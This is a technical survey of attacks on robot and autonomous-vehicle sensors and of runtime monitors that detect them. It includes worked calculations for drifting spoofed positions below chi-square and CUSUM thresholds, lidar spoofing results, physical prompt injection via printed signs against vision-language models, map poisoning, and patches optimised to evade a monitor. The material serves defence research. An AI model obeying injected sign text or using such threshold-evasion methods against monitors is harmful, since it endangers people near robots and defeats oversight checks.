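The filter in the first wall example had an innovation variance of 0.05 m² and a gain of 0.8, so it moved its estimate by 80% of each innovation. If a spoofed position signal jumped by 2.9 m, the NIS would be about 168, and a 99% gate, which has a threshold of 6.63, would reject the reading.

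Suppose the false signal instead moves away from the true position by $d = 0.3$ m at each step. Each accepted reading pulls the estimate after it, so the next innovation contains only the new drift and the part of the last innovation that the filter left uncorrected:

$$\nu_t = d + (1-K)\,\nu_{t-1}$$

With a gain of $K = 0.8$, the innovation settles at $d/K = 0.375$ m.

| Step | False signal's offset | Innovation | NIS | Error of the estimate |
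|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 m | 0.300 m | 1.8 | 0.24 m |
| 2 | 0.6 m | 0.360 m | 2.6 | 0.53 m |
| 3 | 0.9 m | 0.372 m | 2.8 | 0.83 m |
| 10 | 3.0 m | 0.375 m | 2.8 | 2.93 m |

At ten readings a second, the estimate is off by 2.9 m after one second. No reading has come close to the threshold, and the filter's reported standard deviation is still 9 cm.

The table leaves out noise. With ordinary noise, the gate would reject about 18% of these readings, which might attract attention. A more patient attacker could make the readings drift by 0.1 m per step. The gate would then reject only about 2% of readings, compared with 1% when nothing is wrong, and the estimate would be 2.9 m off after three seconds.

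The gate does not limit the total error from a series of false readings, because each prediction already includes the effect of the earlier readings.

### What limits the drift

Without noise, the fastest steady drift that passes a gate with threshold $\gamma$ is

$$d_{\max} = K\sqrt{\gamma S}$$

or 0.46 m per step in this example. A tighter noise model reduces both $K$ and $S$. If accurate wheel sensors cut the variance of the predicted position from 0.04 to 0.0025 m², the gain falls to 0.2 and the limit to about 6 cm per step, eight times slower. The robot's motion measurements have to be that accurate in practice, or the gate will reject good readings.

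A cumulative test also slows the attacker. The CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 8 would raise an alarm at the eighth step of the 0.3 m drift, when the estimate is 2.3 m off. But an attacker who knows the allowance can keep each innovation below half a standard deviation and still cause a drift of about 9 cm per step, or 2.9 m in 33 steps.

To limit the total error, the robot needs a reference that the attacker can't influence. One option is dead reckoning, which adds up the robot's own measured movements from a trusted starting point. In this example, the motion measurements have a standard deviation of about 18 cm per step, or 0.57 m over ten steps. A shift of 2.9 m over those ten steps would therefore be about five standard deviations. A drift of 9 cm per step would take about 27 steps to cross a 99% threshold, and by then the estimate would be 2.4 m off.

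Random motion errors grow only with the square root of the number of steps, so a steady drift caused by an attacker eventually exceeds them. However, a worn tyre causes an error that also grows steadily, and this could hide a slower drift. A lidar that measures position against a map doesn't accumulate error this way, so it could limit even a very slow attack if the filter doesn't reject its measurements.

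### When a filter rejects the good sensor

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found that a filter could do this. They studied the localisation software in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. The software combined satellite (GPS) positions, positions found by matching lidar scans to a stored map, and inertial measurements of acceleration and rotation. A chi-square test screened the readings.

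They first searched for the most damaging sequence of ten false GPS positions, one per second. On a simulated drive without sensor noise, no sequence moved the estimate by more than 7.6 cm, because five accurate lidar positions arrived between every two GPS positions and corrected it. On a four-minute recording of real driving, the error stayed below the 0.9 m needed to push a car off a local road in 76% of the ten-second windows, but in 14% it exceeded 2 m and grew exponentially.

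In the vulnerable windows, the filter and the lidar matching both tended to report more uncertainty than usual. The filter therefore gave more weight to the GPS, and its position estimate moved towards the false position. Once the estimate had moved far enough, the correct lidar positions failed the chi-square test, and the filter discarded them as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over effect.

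Their full attack waits for such a period and then increases the false offset. In tests on six recordings, two-minute attacks using the best settings for each recording pushed the estimated position far enough to put a car off the road at least 97% of the time and in the wrong lane at least 91.3% of the time. An attacker wouldn't know the best settings in advance. With settings chosen from earlier trials, the rates fell to 84.2% and 80.7%.

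On the Apollo recording, random false positions achieved the off-road goal 3.7% of the time and the wrong-lane goal 0.2% of the time, compared with 98% and 97% for the deliberate attack. The gate therefore worked well against random errors, the kind it was designed for.

Shen and colleagues ran these tests on recorded data and in a simulator, not on a real car. In the simulator, the complete Apollo system hit a road barrier or a stop sign. They assumed that the attacker could follow the car and track its position precisely. Apollo relied on localisation alone to tell whether the car had left its lane, so a separate check against the lane markings might have exposed the error.

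### Hiding a pedestrian at 60 km/h

Early lidar spoofing experiments used stationary or very slow targets, so it was unclear whether such attacks were a threat on the road. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues aimed lasers from the roadside at a car driving at up to 60 km/h, starting from about 110 m away. A person drove the car, and the researchers checked whether detection software could find a pedestrian in the lidar data.

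With one recent lidar and the car travelling at 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 m away, which is the braking distance at this speed, excluding reaction time. Without the attack, the software detected the pedestrian every time at distances between 10 and 40 m.

Another lidar used pulse fingerprinting, which checks whether a returning pulse matches the one the sensor sent. A modified attack hid the pedestrian completely between 40 and 70 m, but its success rate fell to 50% between 20 and 30 m. The 50% figure may overstate the attack's effect, because the software found the pedestrian in only 49% of cases at that distance without any attack.

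The experimenters also attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. At 5 km/h, it failed to detect an inflatable car and hit it. Without the attack, it stopped 7 m short. In another test at 15 km/h, the attack created a false wall, and the vehicle stopped and stayed there. These tests were much slower than those with the human driver, and they used an older lidar with a predictable scan pattern. Creating a false object requires knowing where the lidar will scan next, and newer models prevent this by randomising their timing.

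Hiding an object is harder to prevent, but it may leave evidence. The attack replaces genuine points across a whole section of the scan with a distinctive random pattern, which Sato and colleagues suggest testing for. A prior map could also help. If the pedestrian had really left, the lidar would measure the wall or road behind them, so the robot should treat a section with neither a person nor the mapped background as a blocked sensor rather than as free space. Sato and colleagues recommend slowing down when a sensor is unavailable.

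Extra lidars may not help much. Lidars that scan the same area interfere with each other, so manufacturers tend to give each one a separate area. Cameras and radar provide a more independent check, but researchers have found ways to attack those too.

### False points that move the robot

Lidar spoofing can also corrupt the robot's position estimate. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes the first real-world attack of this kind on a robot travelling a long distance. Early attacks worked mainly in places with few distinctive surfaces, because elsewhere the many correct points outweighed the false ones.

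*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame this with false walls that pull the position estimate consistently in one direction. The walls move between scans, but by less than the distance at which the matching program rejects a point as an outlier. Like the slow GPS drift, this attack works by staying within a threshold meant for accidental errors.

Their defence compares the speed and direction of travel estimated from the lidar with those from dead reckoning. If the difference is too large, the robot discards the lidar position and relies on dead reckoning until the attack ends. They report that this detects the position errors caused by the attack with more than 90% accuracy, using only sensors that most robots already have. When lidar localisation restarts, the program assumes the robot kept a constant velocity in the meantime. Any error in that assumption carries over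 to the new position, unless the robot can correct it with a trusted map.

Checking the origin of each pulse doesn't stop every attack. *MirrorDrift* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) used a motor to turn a flat mirror beside the route. The mirror reflects the lidar's own pulses, so they pass the fingerprint check, but the resulting points are in the wrong places. On a recent car lidar with fingerprinting, the position error reached 6.03 m, about twenty times the 0.29 m that Reid and colleagues allow on a local street. The mirror again moved slowly enough to keep the false points within the outlier limit. In simulation, a carefully placed mirror caused about six times the error of a randomly placed one, so an ordinary shop window would probably do much less harm.

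### Attacks on the sensors of VLA models

A VLA model usually has no gate for an attacker to get past. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four such models against six attacks on cameras and two on microphones. They simulated the attacks on the LIBERO tasks, then carried them out on a real robot arm that had to pick up and place a block. The table shows results for two of the models. The simulation figures are averaged over the four task groups at the strongest setting.

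| Attack on the camera | π0, simulated | π0, real arm | OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 10 of 10 | 97% | 8 of 10 |
| Laser glare | 53% | 0 of 10 | 48% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected image | 91% | 1 of 10 | 93% | 1 of 10 |
| Coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference | 93% | 6 of 10 | 96% | 0 of 10 |
| Missing image rows from electromagnetic interference | 76% | 0 of 10 | 66% | 0 of 10 |
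| Coloured stripes from a laser | 76% | 3 of 10 | 83% | 0 of 10 |
| Blur from ultrasound | 61% | 1 of 10 | 45% | 0 of 10 |

Performance fell far more on the real arm than in simulation, although Lu and colleagues describe the two sets of results as strongly aligned. A projected image hardly affected either model in simulation but made nine of ten real attempts fail. The real test used only one task, and the models had only an hour of demonstrations from that setup, so they may have been less reliable to begin with. Still, a good score in simulation was poor evidence of safety. Some failures were dangerous, with grippers opening unexpectedly or the arm hitting objects.

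These attacks corrupt the images but leave the joint readings intact, so the robot still has some accurate information, though its policy may not use it well. Each wrong movement also changes what the camera sees next, so errors in perception and movement amplify each other, as *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) explains. The ultrasound attack disturbs the motion sensor that stabilises the camera image. An attacker can therefore interfere with inertial sensors too, so defences that rely on dead reckoning may also be vulnerable.

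The microphone attacks either drowned out the instruction or added a false order not to move. With the false order, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 7% of the Spatial tasks and none of the others, whereas π0 still averaged 78%. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to a component that makes OpenVLA-OFT follow instructions more closely, which helps when the instruction is genuine but also makes the robot easier to stop with a false one.

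One defence is to mix attacked images into the training data. This raised the original OpenVLA's success on Object tasks under medium-strength ultrasound blur from 0% to 67%, but raised its success on Goal tasks under a projected image only from 26% to 28%. The tests used the same six kinds of attack as the training, so they don't show how the models would handle a new kind.

Such training can also teach a policy to ignore useful information. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), training with artificially varied images seemed to make a small VLA model resistant to a spotlight attack in simulation, but real-world tests showed that the model had learned to ignore colour. Even when the training works, the robot gets no warning that someone is interfering with its camera.

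### Misleading signs

Robots that use vision-language models can read text in their surroundings, so an attacker can mislead them with a printed sign. The camera works correctly and the sign is there, but its words are false or contain an instruction the robot shouldn't follow. A vote among cameras can't detect this, because they all capture the same words.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method for choosing both the text of an attack and where to place it. The attacks succeeded 70% to 98% of the time in two simulators, without access to the model or to the user's request. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested similar attacks on twelve models for wearable devices rather than robots. Models from the Claude and GPT families were generally less vulnerable than others, and larger models weren't necessarily safer. Tasks involving navigation or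 safety judgements were among the easiest to influence, which is concerning for robots.

A robot can reduce the risk by treating text as a claim to check rather than as a command. If a sign in the office corridor says a doorway is closed, the robot can check with its depth camera. A sign that says a blocked path is safe shouldn't override the lidar. The robot can't check some signs this way, such as a notice that a floor is wet, but ignoring all of them would also be unsafe.

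### Corrupting the map

An attacker who changes the map can make the robot's own checks reject accurate sensor readings. For example, if the map shows a wall 1 m from its real position, an accurate lidar reading produces a large innovation, and the gate rejects it.

An attacker can feed false data to the robot's sensors while it is building or updating its map. Nagata and colleagues cite an experiment by Fukunaga and colleagues in which random false lidar points corrupted a map while it was being built and made later localisation less accurate, mainly in height. Maps that update quickly, such as the occupancy grid with limited certainty, are easier to corrupt, and a false obstruction can remain in the map after the attacker has left.

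An attacker can also tamper with stored data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists memory poisoning, in which false entries in a robot's memory cause it to repeat unsafe behaviour. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK* that a compromised cloud service could feed false information to the model that controls a robot. Feng and colleagues include cloud-hosted maps in their model of a connected car's data systems. An attacker who alters a map that many cars download could affect all of them.

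An attacker can make a correct map wrong without access to it by moving objects in the real world. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes an attack that exploits a navigating robot's assumption that its landmarks stay in place.

Integrity calculations usually treat such errors as rare and independent. On that assumption, the chance that all four landmarks in the corridor were wrong was one in a trillion. But an attacker who can edit the map file can move four landmarks about as easily as one. If the attacker moves all four by the same amount, the robot detects nothing, as with the surveyor's error.

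A digital signature on the map file lets the robot detect unauthorised edits, but the signature can't show that the map was right when the operator signed it, or that nobody has moved the landmarks since. For maps that robots update themselves, it helps to keep a reversible log of changes and to require evidence from separate visits before making a change permanent.

### How many sensors can an attacker control?

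A theorem from control theory sets a limit on what any defence can achieve. Suppose a robot's state changes according to a known rule, and each sensor $i$ reports

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t, \qquad y_{i,t} = C_i x_t + a_{i,t}$$

The matrix $A$ describes the motion, and $C_i$ describes what sensor $i$ measures. The term $a_{i,t}$ is zero if sensor $i$ is not under attack and can take any value if it is. The attacker controls at most $s$ sensors, but which ones is unknown. The state is observable from a set of sensors if their attack-free readings over time fit only one possible state. By the theorem, the robot can always recover its true state if and only if the state remains observable no matter which $2s$ sensors are removed.

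To see why the robot needs this much redundancy, suppose removing some group of $2s$ sensors makes the state unobservable. Then two different states, such as "in the corridor" and "in the kitchen", produce the same readings on all the remaining sensors. If the robot is in the corridor, an attacker who controls half of the removed group can make those sensors report the kitchen. If the robot is in the kitchen, an attacker who controls the other half can make those sensors report the corridor. The robot receives the same readings in both cases, so no program can be right in both.

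The condition is also sufficient. With $p$ sensors in total, the robot can look for a state that fits the readings of at least $p-s$ sensors. The true state fits, because at least $p-s$ sensors are uncompromised. If a second state also fit, the two groups of sensors would share at least $p-2s$ members, whose readings would fit both states. Under the condition, those shared sensors are enough to determine the state, so the two states must be the same.

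If every sensor measures the complete state, the theorem requires $2s+1$ sensors, the same number as a majority vote. The requirement is stricter when sensors measure different things. Suppose a robot has GPS, a lidar matched to a map, and wheel sensors, and an attacker controls one of them. Without the GPS and lidar, only the wheel sensors remain, and they measure movement but not the starting position, so the robot can't recover from every possible attack. If the GPS and lidar positions differ by a constant 3 m from the start, the wheel measurements are consistent with both. If the GPS position drifts during the journey, the wheel measurements can help identify it as false.

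Detecting an attack takes less redundancy than recovering from it. Detection requires only that the state remain observable after any $s$ sensors are removed, because the attacker then can't make all the readings fit a false state. The robot with GPS, lidar and wheels meets this condition, so it can detect the 3 m disagreement and stop, even though it can't tell which position is right.

The theorem assumes exact models and no noise. With noise, a robot can only recover its state to within some margin, and a small enough attack can go undetected within that margin. The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout and can't alter the robot's motion commands. Finding the uncompromised sensors may take a long search, since there are 4,060 ways to choose three possibly compromised sensors from 30.

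The most doubtful assumption for a robot with a prior map is probably that each $C_i$ is correct. The map is part of $C_i$ for every sensor the robot matches against it. If a lidar and two cameras all use the same map, one false edit to the map counts as an attack on three sensors, and the robot would need seven complete position sensors to be sure of recovering.

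## How can a learned policy be made to detect a conflict while it runs?

An ordinary VLA model outputs only a movement, so engineers who want warnings of conflicts have to run a monitor alongside it. Most monitors work like a Kalman filter's gate. They predict what the camera should show, using a source independent of the policy's vision, such as the joint sensors or the last command. If the camera images differ from the prediction by more than a threshold set on normal runs, the monitor raises an alarm. The source has to be independent because a false image that also changed the prediction might leave no difference to detect.

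### Comparing the camera image with the joint angles

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) presents a monitor of this kind, built to detect adversarial patches. These are patterns that an attacker optimises until they make a network output wrong movements. The attacker can develop a patch on a public VLA model and use it against versions trained further for different tasks. In simulation, each of seven patches cut OpenVLA's average success on the LIBERO tasks from 68% to under 5%.

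Some of these patches produce features in the vision network that resemble the robot's own arm, but at the patch's location. Others suppress the features of the real arm. The joint sensors don't respond to a printed pattern, so they still give the arm's true position. The monitor compares the two in four steps:

1. From the joint angles and the known shape of the wrist and gripper, the program calculates where the arm is in space. The camera's calibration (its position, angle and lens parameters) then gives the cells of the image in which the arm should appear.
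2. For each cell, the program takes the features that the policy's vision network computed. It calculates their squared Mahalanobis distance from typical robot features and from typical background features, using means and covariances from clean training images. The background distance minus the robot distance is high if the cell looks like part of the robot.
3. The program converts these differences into weights $w_k$ that add up to one. Cells that look most like the robot get the most weight.
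4. It measures the distance $d_k$ from each cell to the nearest cell where the arm should appear, and combines the distances into the alarm score

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k\, d_k^2}$$

The score is zero if all the weight is on cells where the arm should appear. If 10% of the weight is on a patch eight cells away, the score is √(0.1 × 64), or about 2.5 cells.

Wang and colleagues set the threshold without attacks. They pasted random noise patches onto clean training images and chose a threshold that kept false alarms on those images below 5%. With this threshold, the monitor detected 97.8% of attacked frames for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, and raised false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean frames. If errors were independent, a 1.7% rate would cause at least one false alarm in more than half of 50-frame sequences.

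They also compared the monitor with image-only methods using AUROC, the probability that a random attacked frame scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Against patches, the monitor averaged at least 0.986, but an image-only method that looks for unusual features did slightly better on π0. The joint angles helped much more when the attack added a natural-looking picture of a second robot arm. The monitor then scored 0.974 on OpenVLA and 0.950 on π0, compared with 0.781 and 0.713 for the best image-only method.

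### From detection to a working robot

After an alarm, the program finds the parts of the image that contribute most to the score and hides them from the vision network one at a time. It stops when the score falls below the threshold or when it reaches a limit on how much it may hide. It never hides the region where the arm should be. The table shows average success over the four LIBERO task groups.

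| Attack | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, defended | π0, no defence | π0, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 68% | 92% | 92% |
| Patch that suppresses the arm's features | 2% | 62% | 21% | 89% |
| Patch that imitates the arm's features | 0% | 63% | 76% | 92% |
| Picture of a second arm | 4% | 60% | 45% | 83% |

Success without an attack stayed the same, so the false alarms did little harm.

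Controlling a real robot arm, OpenVLA put a yellow duck in a blue bowl in 19 of 20 trials without an attack and in 5 of 20 with an attack patch in view. With the defence on, the monitor detected the attack in all 20 trials and the robot completed the task in 16. With so few trials, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as about 86%, and the trials covered only one task and one type of patch.

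An attacker who knows about the monitor can try to design a patch that evades it. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding the alarm score to the quantity that the attacker minimises. When the score had a small weight, the patch still disrupted the robot, but the monitor detected it. A large weight made the patch harder to detect, but it then did little more harm than random noise. This is encouraging, but they tested only one attack method, on one model and one task group, and a better optimiser might find a patch that both disrupts the robot and evades the monitor.

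The monitor also checks only the arm, so it misses errors about other objects whatever the threshold. An attack that makes the network mistake a cup for the bowl can leave the arm's features intact and go undetected. The monitor also misses an object that has moved since training. The arm is where the joint sensors place it, so the score stays low while the policy reaches for the object's old position.

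### What if the joint angles or the calibration are wrong?

Like any disagreement between two sensors, the alarm score doesn't show which source is wrong. The camera calibration is itself a prior map, because it records where the camera was when somebody calibrated it, and it goes out of date if somebody bumps the camera.

Wang and colleagues simulated a moved camera by rotating the camera view while the program kept the old calibration. The monitor's AUROC for a 3° shift was 0.85 for OpenVLA and 0.88 for π0, and it was between 0.94 and 0.98 for shifts of 5° to 9°. The monitor can therefore detect a moved camera, which is useful because moved cameras reduced the success of both π0.5 and X-VLA in LIBERO-RIG. The right response to this alarm is to recalibrate the robot rather than hide parts of the image, because the image is accurate.

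A faulty joint sensor can trigger the same alarm. If a shoulder sensor reads 5° too high and the gripper is 60 cm from the shoulder, the calculated gripper position is about 5 cm off. The rest of the image can help separate the causes, because a moved camera shifts the whole scene, including the table, while a joint fault creates a mismatch only for the arm. A second camera can also help, since a joint fault should cause a mismatch in both views, while a bump usually affects only one.

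These comparisons don't detect errors that cancel out. Technicians often calibrate a camera by moving the arm to known positions and recording where it appears in the image. If a joint sensor is already wrong, the calibration compensates for part of its error, so the arm's calculated position may match the image even though both the calibration and the joint angle are wrong. An attacker who controls both the joint readings and the image could produce a similar false match, so the method's guarantee of independence depends on trusted joint sensors. An occasional check against a marker fixed to the table would provide a reference that doesn't depend on the arm.

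### Checking that the image changes when the robot moves

A comparison of one image with one set of joint angles can miss a delayed or frozen image if the arm has barely moved. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActFovea*, therefore check changes over time. Their program calculates where the gripper should appear and how it should move across the image, based on the joint angles and recent commands. It then combines several signals into a single risk score:

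- the distance between the expected gripper position in the image and the observed one
- whether the image moves in the expected direction and by the expected amount
- the age of the image, any missing motion, and how closely the image matches earlier frames
- whether the joint readings changed as the commands should have changed them

The program uses the pattern of signals to identify the type of disturbance and determine whether enough good information remains to continue. It treats a short delay as recoverable because new images still arrive in order. If the same frame keeps repeating while the joints move, it treats the disturbance as unrecoverable and halts the robot.

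An image overlay is recoverable if some of the original image shows through. In the tests, a checker pattern appeared in both camera streams after a short clean period. If the pattern has brightness $Q$ and opacity $\alpha$, and the camera image shows brightness $P$, the original brightness is

$$X = \frac{P - \alpha Q}{1-\alpha}$$

For example, a pattern with brightness 200 and opacity 0.4 turns an original brightness of 100 into 140, and the formula recovers the 100. The program estimates $Q$ and $\alpha$ by comparing the first altered image with the last clean one, so the method fails if the pattern was there from the start. It also fails for an opaque sticker, because $\alpha$ is then 1 and the image contains nothing of what is behind the sticker.

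Yu and colleagues tested the program with π0 on all 40 LIBERO tasks, with 2,000 attempts per condition. Besides the overlay, they delayed the images by three frames or added a smooth drift to the planned movements. The table compares ActFovea with simpler methods and with a version that doesn't identify the type of disturbance.

| Method | No disturbance | Movement drift | Delayed images | Overlay |
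|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 93.0% | 83.1% | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| Replanning more often | 91.7% | 89.9% | 70.7% | 32.4% |
| Pausing when images are old | 93.1% | 84.9% | 0.0% | 48.5% |
| ActFovea without disturbance types | not reported | 87.5% | 80.5% | 41.7% |
| Full ActFovea | 93.8% | 90.1% | 86.0% | 90.3% |

Replanning more often was almost as good as ActFovea against drift but worsened performance under the other two disturbances. Pausing when images were old reduced success to zero under a constant delay, because the images never became recent enough for the robot to resume. The version that did not distinguish between types of disturbance did worse on overlays than π0 with no protection, so a monitor that detects a conflict but misidentifies its cause can do more harm than having no monitor.

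With frozen images, π0 alone succeeded in 3% of attempts. ActFovea halted the robot in all 2,000 attempts, after an average of two further movement steps. Without the halt, the robot made about 259 more movements after the program detected the problem. Yu and colleagues don't claim that the halt prevents collisions, and all of these tests were in simulation. The overlay detector looks for a region that appears suddenly and then stays in place, so the 90.3% may not carry over to a pattern that moves or appears gradually.

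### Reading the policy's features

Other monitors use the policy's internal features to detect failure. *SAFE* (2025) found that a VLA model's features during failed attempts tend to fall in the same region, even when the tasks differ. A small network with one or two layers computes a failure score from these features, adding less than a millisecond per decision.

In simulation, SAFE's average AUROC was 0.81 to 0.82 on tasks it was trained on and 0.77 to 0.78 on new tasks. A simpler score, based on Mahalanobis distances from the features of earlier successes and failures, reached 0.80 on the training tasks but only 0.67 on new ones. Methods that used the model's confidence in its output did little better than guessing on the training tasks.

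Unlike the usual approach, SAFE computes its score from the same features that a false image can corrupt. It can detect that a policy is failing, for instance after the policy misses a grasp and carries on to the placing movement. But if a false image produces ordinary features, SAFE may not detect a problem until the task visibly goes wrong.

SAFE also needs examples of failure, which may not include the kind that occurs later. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, learned their scores from successful runs only. Their best score uses a network that transforms ordinary observations into noise with a bell-curve distribution. The score is the squared length $|Z|^2$ of the vector $Z$ that the network produces from an observation, so a high score means the observation is far from the centre of the curve and therefore unusual. If the transformation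 were perfect, the scores of ordinary observations would follow a chi-square distribution, as the NIS does for a correct Kalman filter.

One of their tests raised a simulated camera by 10 cm partway through a task. The best score in each simulated test had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracy on failures and on successes) of about 76%. On real robots, the figure was about 74%. Xu and colleagues found that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple robot readings, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. A monitor can therefore favor proprioception over vision, like the policies it is meant to check, and miss a conflict that shows up only in the images.

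### Checking whether the policy's plans agree

A policy's consecutive plans provide another signal. Many policies plan several movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) measure how much the overlapping parts differ and add up the differences over the run to get a score. Because a policy may have several good options, they compare distributions of sampled plans rather than single plans. A policy that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right quickly accumulates a high score.

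This method works poorly when a policy is consistently wrong, as may happen when it reaches for an object's old position. In simulated tests dominated by such failures, the consistency score detected only 44% of them. Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model that assesses from video of the run whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two detected 93% of the failures, but false alarms rose by 7 points.

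The vision-language model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to respond. Newer models may be faster, but a progress check still can't detect a problem until the lack of progress is visible. Comparing plans can also be slow. In Xu and colleagues' tests, sampling and comparing 256 plans took 1.45 seconds per step, whereas computing their own score took about 0.04 seconds.

Engineers who use two monitors have to decide how to combine them. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a system that predicted 91% of failures while raising an alarm only if the observations were unusual and the planned movements were highly uncertain. Raising an alarm when either score is high detects more failures sooner, but causes more false alarms. Requiring both scores to be high is risky for the conflicts that matter most here, because a policy may plan a memorised movement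 with low uncertainty in an unusual scene.

### Prediction error from a world model

A world model is a neural network that predicts the next sensor readings from recent readings and the planned movement. It supplies the missing prediction, so the program can compute the innovation by comparing that prediction with the actual reading.

Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, applied this to a robotic crane driven by people and watched by external cameras. Their network outputs a predicted state $\hat{s}$ and a standard deviation $\hat{\sigma}$. The program divides each error by that standard deviation and averages over the last $N$ steps:

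$$e_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=t-N}^{t-1}\frac{|s_{k+1}-\hat{s}_{k+1}|}{\hat{\sigma}_{k+1}}$$

It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance between this average and the errors recorded in normal runs. If the world model always predicts one joint slightly badly, the normal runs contain the same error, so it doesn't cause an alarm.

A second network estimates how the crane is behaving, for example how strongly each motor responds. The world model keeps using the estimate from normal operation instead of the latest one, so it still predicts how a healthy crane would move. If it adapted to a weak motor, its predictions would match the weak motor's movements and the error would shrink, as happens when a Kalman filter follows a faulty sensor.

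The study recorded 240 runs, 160 of which included a collision with the load or a slowed motor. With noisy camera measurements, AWARE classified the runs 26% better than the best alternative, and it identified the slowed motor 88% of the time. With precise motion tracking, its advantage was only 3%. Beddow and colleagues excluded runs with blocked cameras, so the results concern changes in the crane rather than faulty observations.

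Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, tested two alarm scores on two-armed robots handling cables. One is the prediction error, and the other is the world model's uncertainty about its prediction, which rises when the situation is unlike the training data. The uncertainty is closer to the innovation's variance than to the innovation itself, because it doesn't use the new reading. It can warn of an unfamiliar scene before anything goes wrong, but it can also be low when the prediction is incorrect.

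A model that predicts each image from the previous one may also miss a conflict that was there from the start. In the test with the missing salad dressing, the first image showed no bottle, so the model would have been correct to predict no bottle in the next. A prediction error might appear only when the gripper closed on nothing. Touch sensing would help at that moment, and *MAIA* (2026) includes force measurements when it predicts how contact with an object should develop.

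### Choosing the threshold from sound runs

The chi-square gate gets its threshold from a model of the noise. A learned score has no such model, so engineers often use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold by ranking the scores of normal runs.

Suppose an engineer records 99 sound runs and notes the highest score in each. For a false-alarm target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 scores. In general, with $n$ runs and a target of $\alpha$, it is the $k$th smallest score, where

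$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. To see why this works, add one new sound run to the 99. If nothing distinguishes it from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of 5%. The argument doesn't assume a bell curve or any other shape.

The number of calibration runs limits how low a false-alarm rate the test can guarantee. Guaranteeing a rate of 5% takes at least 19 runs, 1% takes 99, and 1 in 10,000 takes 9,999. Agia and colleagues calibrated their real-robot test on 10 runs. The lowest rate they could guarantee with that many is 1 in 11, which would require setting the threshold at the highest score.

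The 5% is also an average over all the sets of calibration runs the engineer might have recorded. With any one set of 99 runs, the real false-alarm rate will usually be between 2% and 10%.

The ranking applies to whole runs rather than single frames because consecutive frames resemble each other. Ward and colleagues therefore use the highest smoothed score from each run. SAFE and the monitor by Xu and colleagues vary their thresholds during a run, since a score that is normal during a grasp may be suspicious while the arm is simply moving.

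Conformal prediction limits false alarms but not missed detections. If the limit is set at 5%, even a score made of random numbers would have a 5% false-alarm rate, but it would miss 95% of conflicts.

### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee holds only while new sound runs resemble the calibration runs. Ward and colleagues list changes in the environment, operator behaviour, worn hardware and sensor drift as reasons it may fail. A harmless change such as new lighting can invalidate the guarantee, but a conflict doesn't, because the guarantee covers only sound runs.

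Xu and colleagues saw this on real robots that folded towels and cleaned up spills. When they crumpled the towel at the start or used a green one, thresholds set under normal conditions flagged most runs, including successful ones. Separate thresholds for each setting worked better, but they required successful runs in each new setting. The successful runs under changed conditions were often slow and jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

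In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained and calibrated a SAFE monitor on runs with added clutter and reworded instructions. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that were correct. The table shows the F1 score on real robot arms in changed conditions, averaged over a range of false-alarm targets.

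| Monitor | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Always predict failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE for both policies. But for π0, predicting failure on every run got a higher F1 score than either monitor, because failures were common and F1 doesn't count successful runs that are correctly left unflagged. Calibrating on varied runs helps with the kinds of variation included, but Rajaprakash and colleagues don't claim that it restores the formal guarantee.

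### Certified masking

A conformal threshold does not protect against an attacker who searches for inputs that score just below it. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence whose guarantee covers every patch up to a given size, including patches designed by someone who knows the defence.

The program has a fixed set of masks, each blanking out one square of the image. The squares overlap enough that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. If the masks are 75 pixels wide and the patch is at most 38 pixels wide, neighbouring masks can be offset by up to 38 pixels.

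The program applies one mask and runs the policy to get a movement. It then adds each of the masks in turn as a second mask and runs the policy each time. If every result is close to the first movement, the program certifies that movement and the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the program tries a different first mask. If no first mask passes, the robot uses the most consistent movement found, without a certificate.

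This works because one of the second masks must have covered the patch. With that mask in place, the image is the same as it would have been without an attack, and so is the policy's output. The certified movement is close to that output, so the attacker can't have changed the movement much, whatever the patch looks like.

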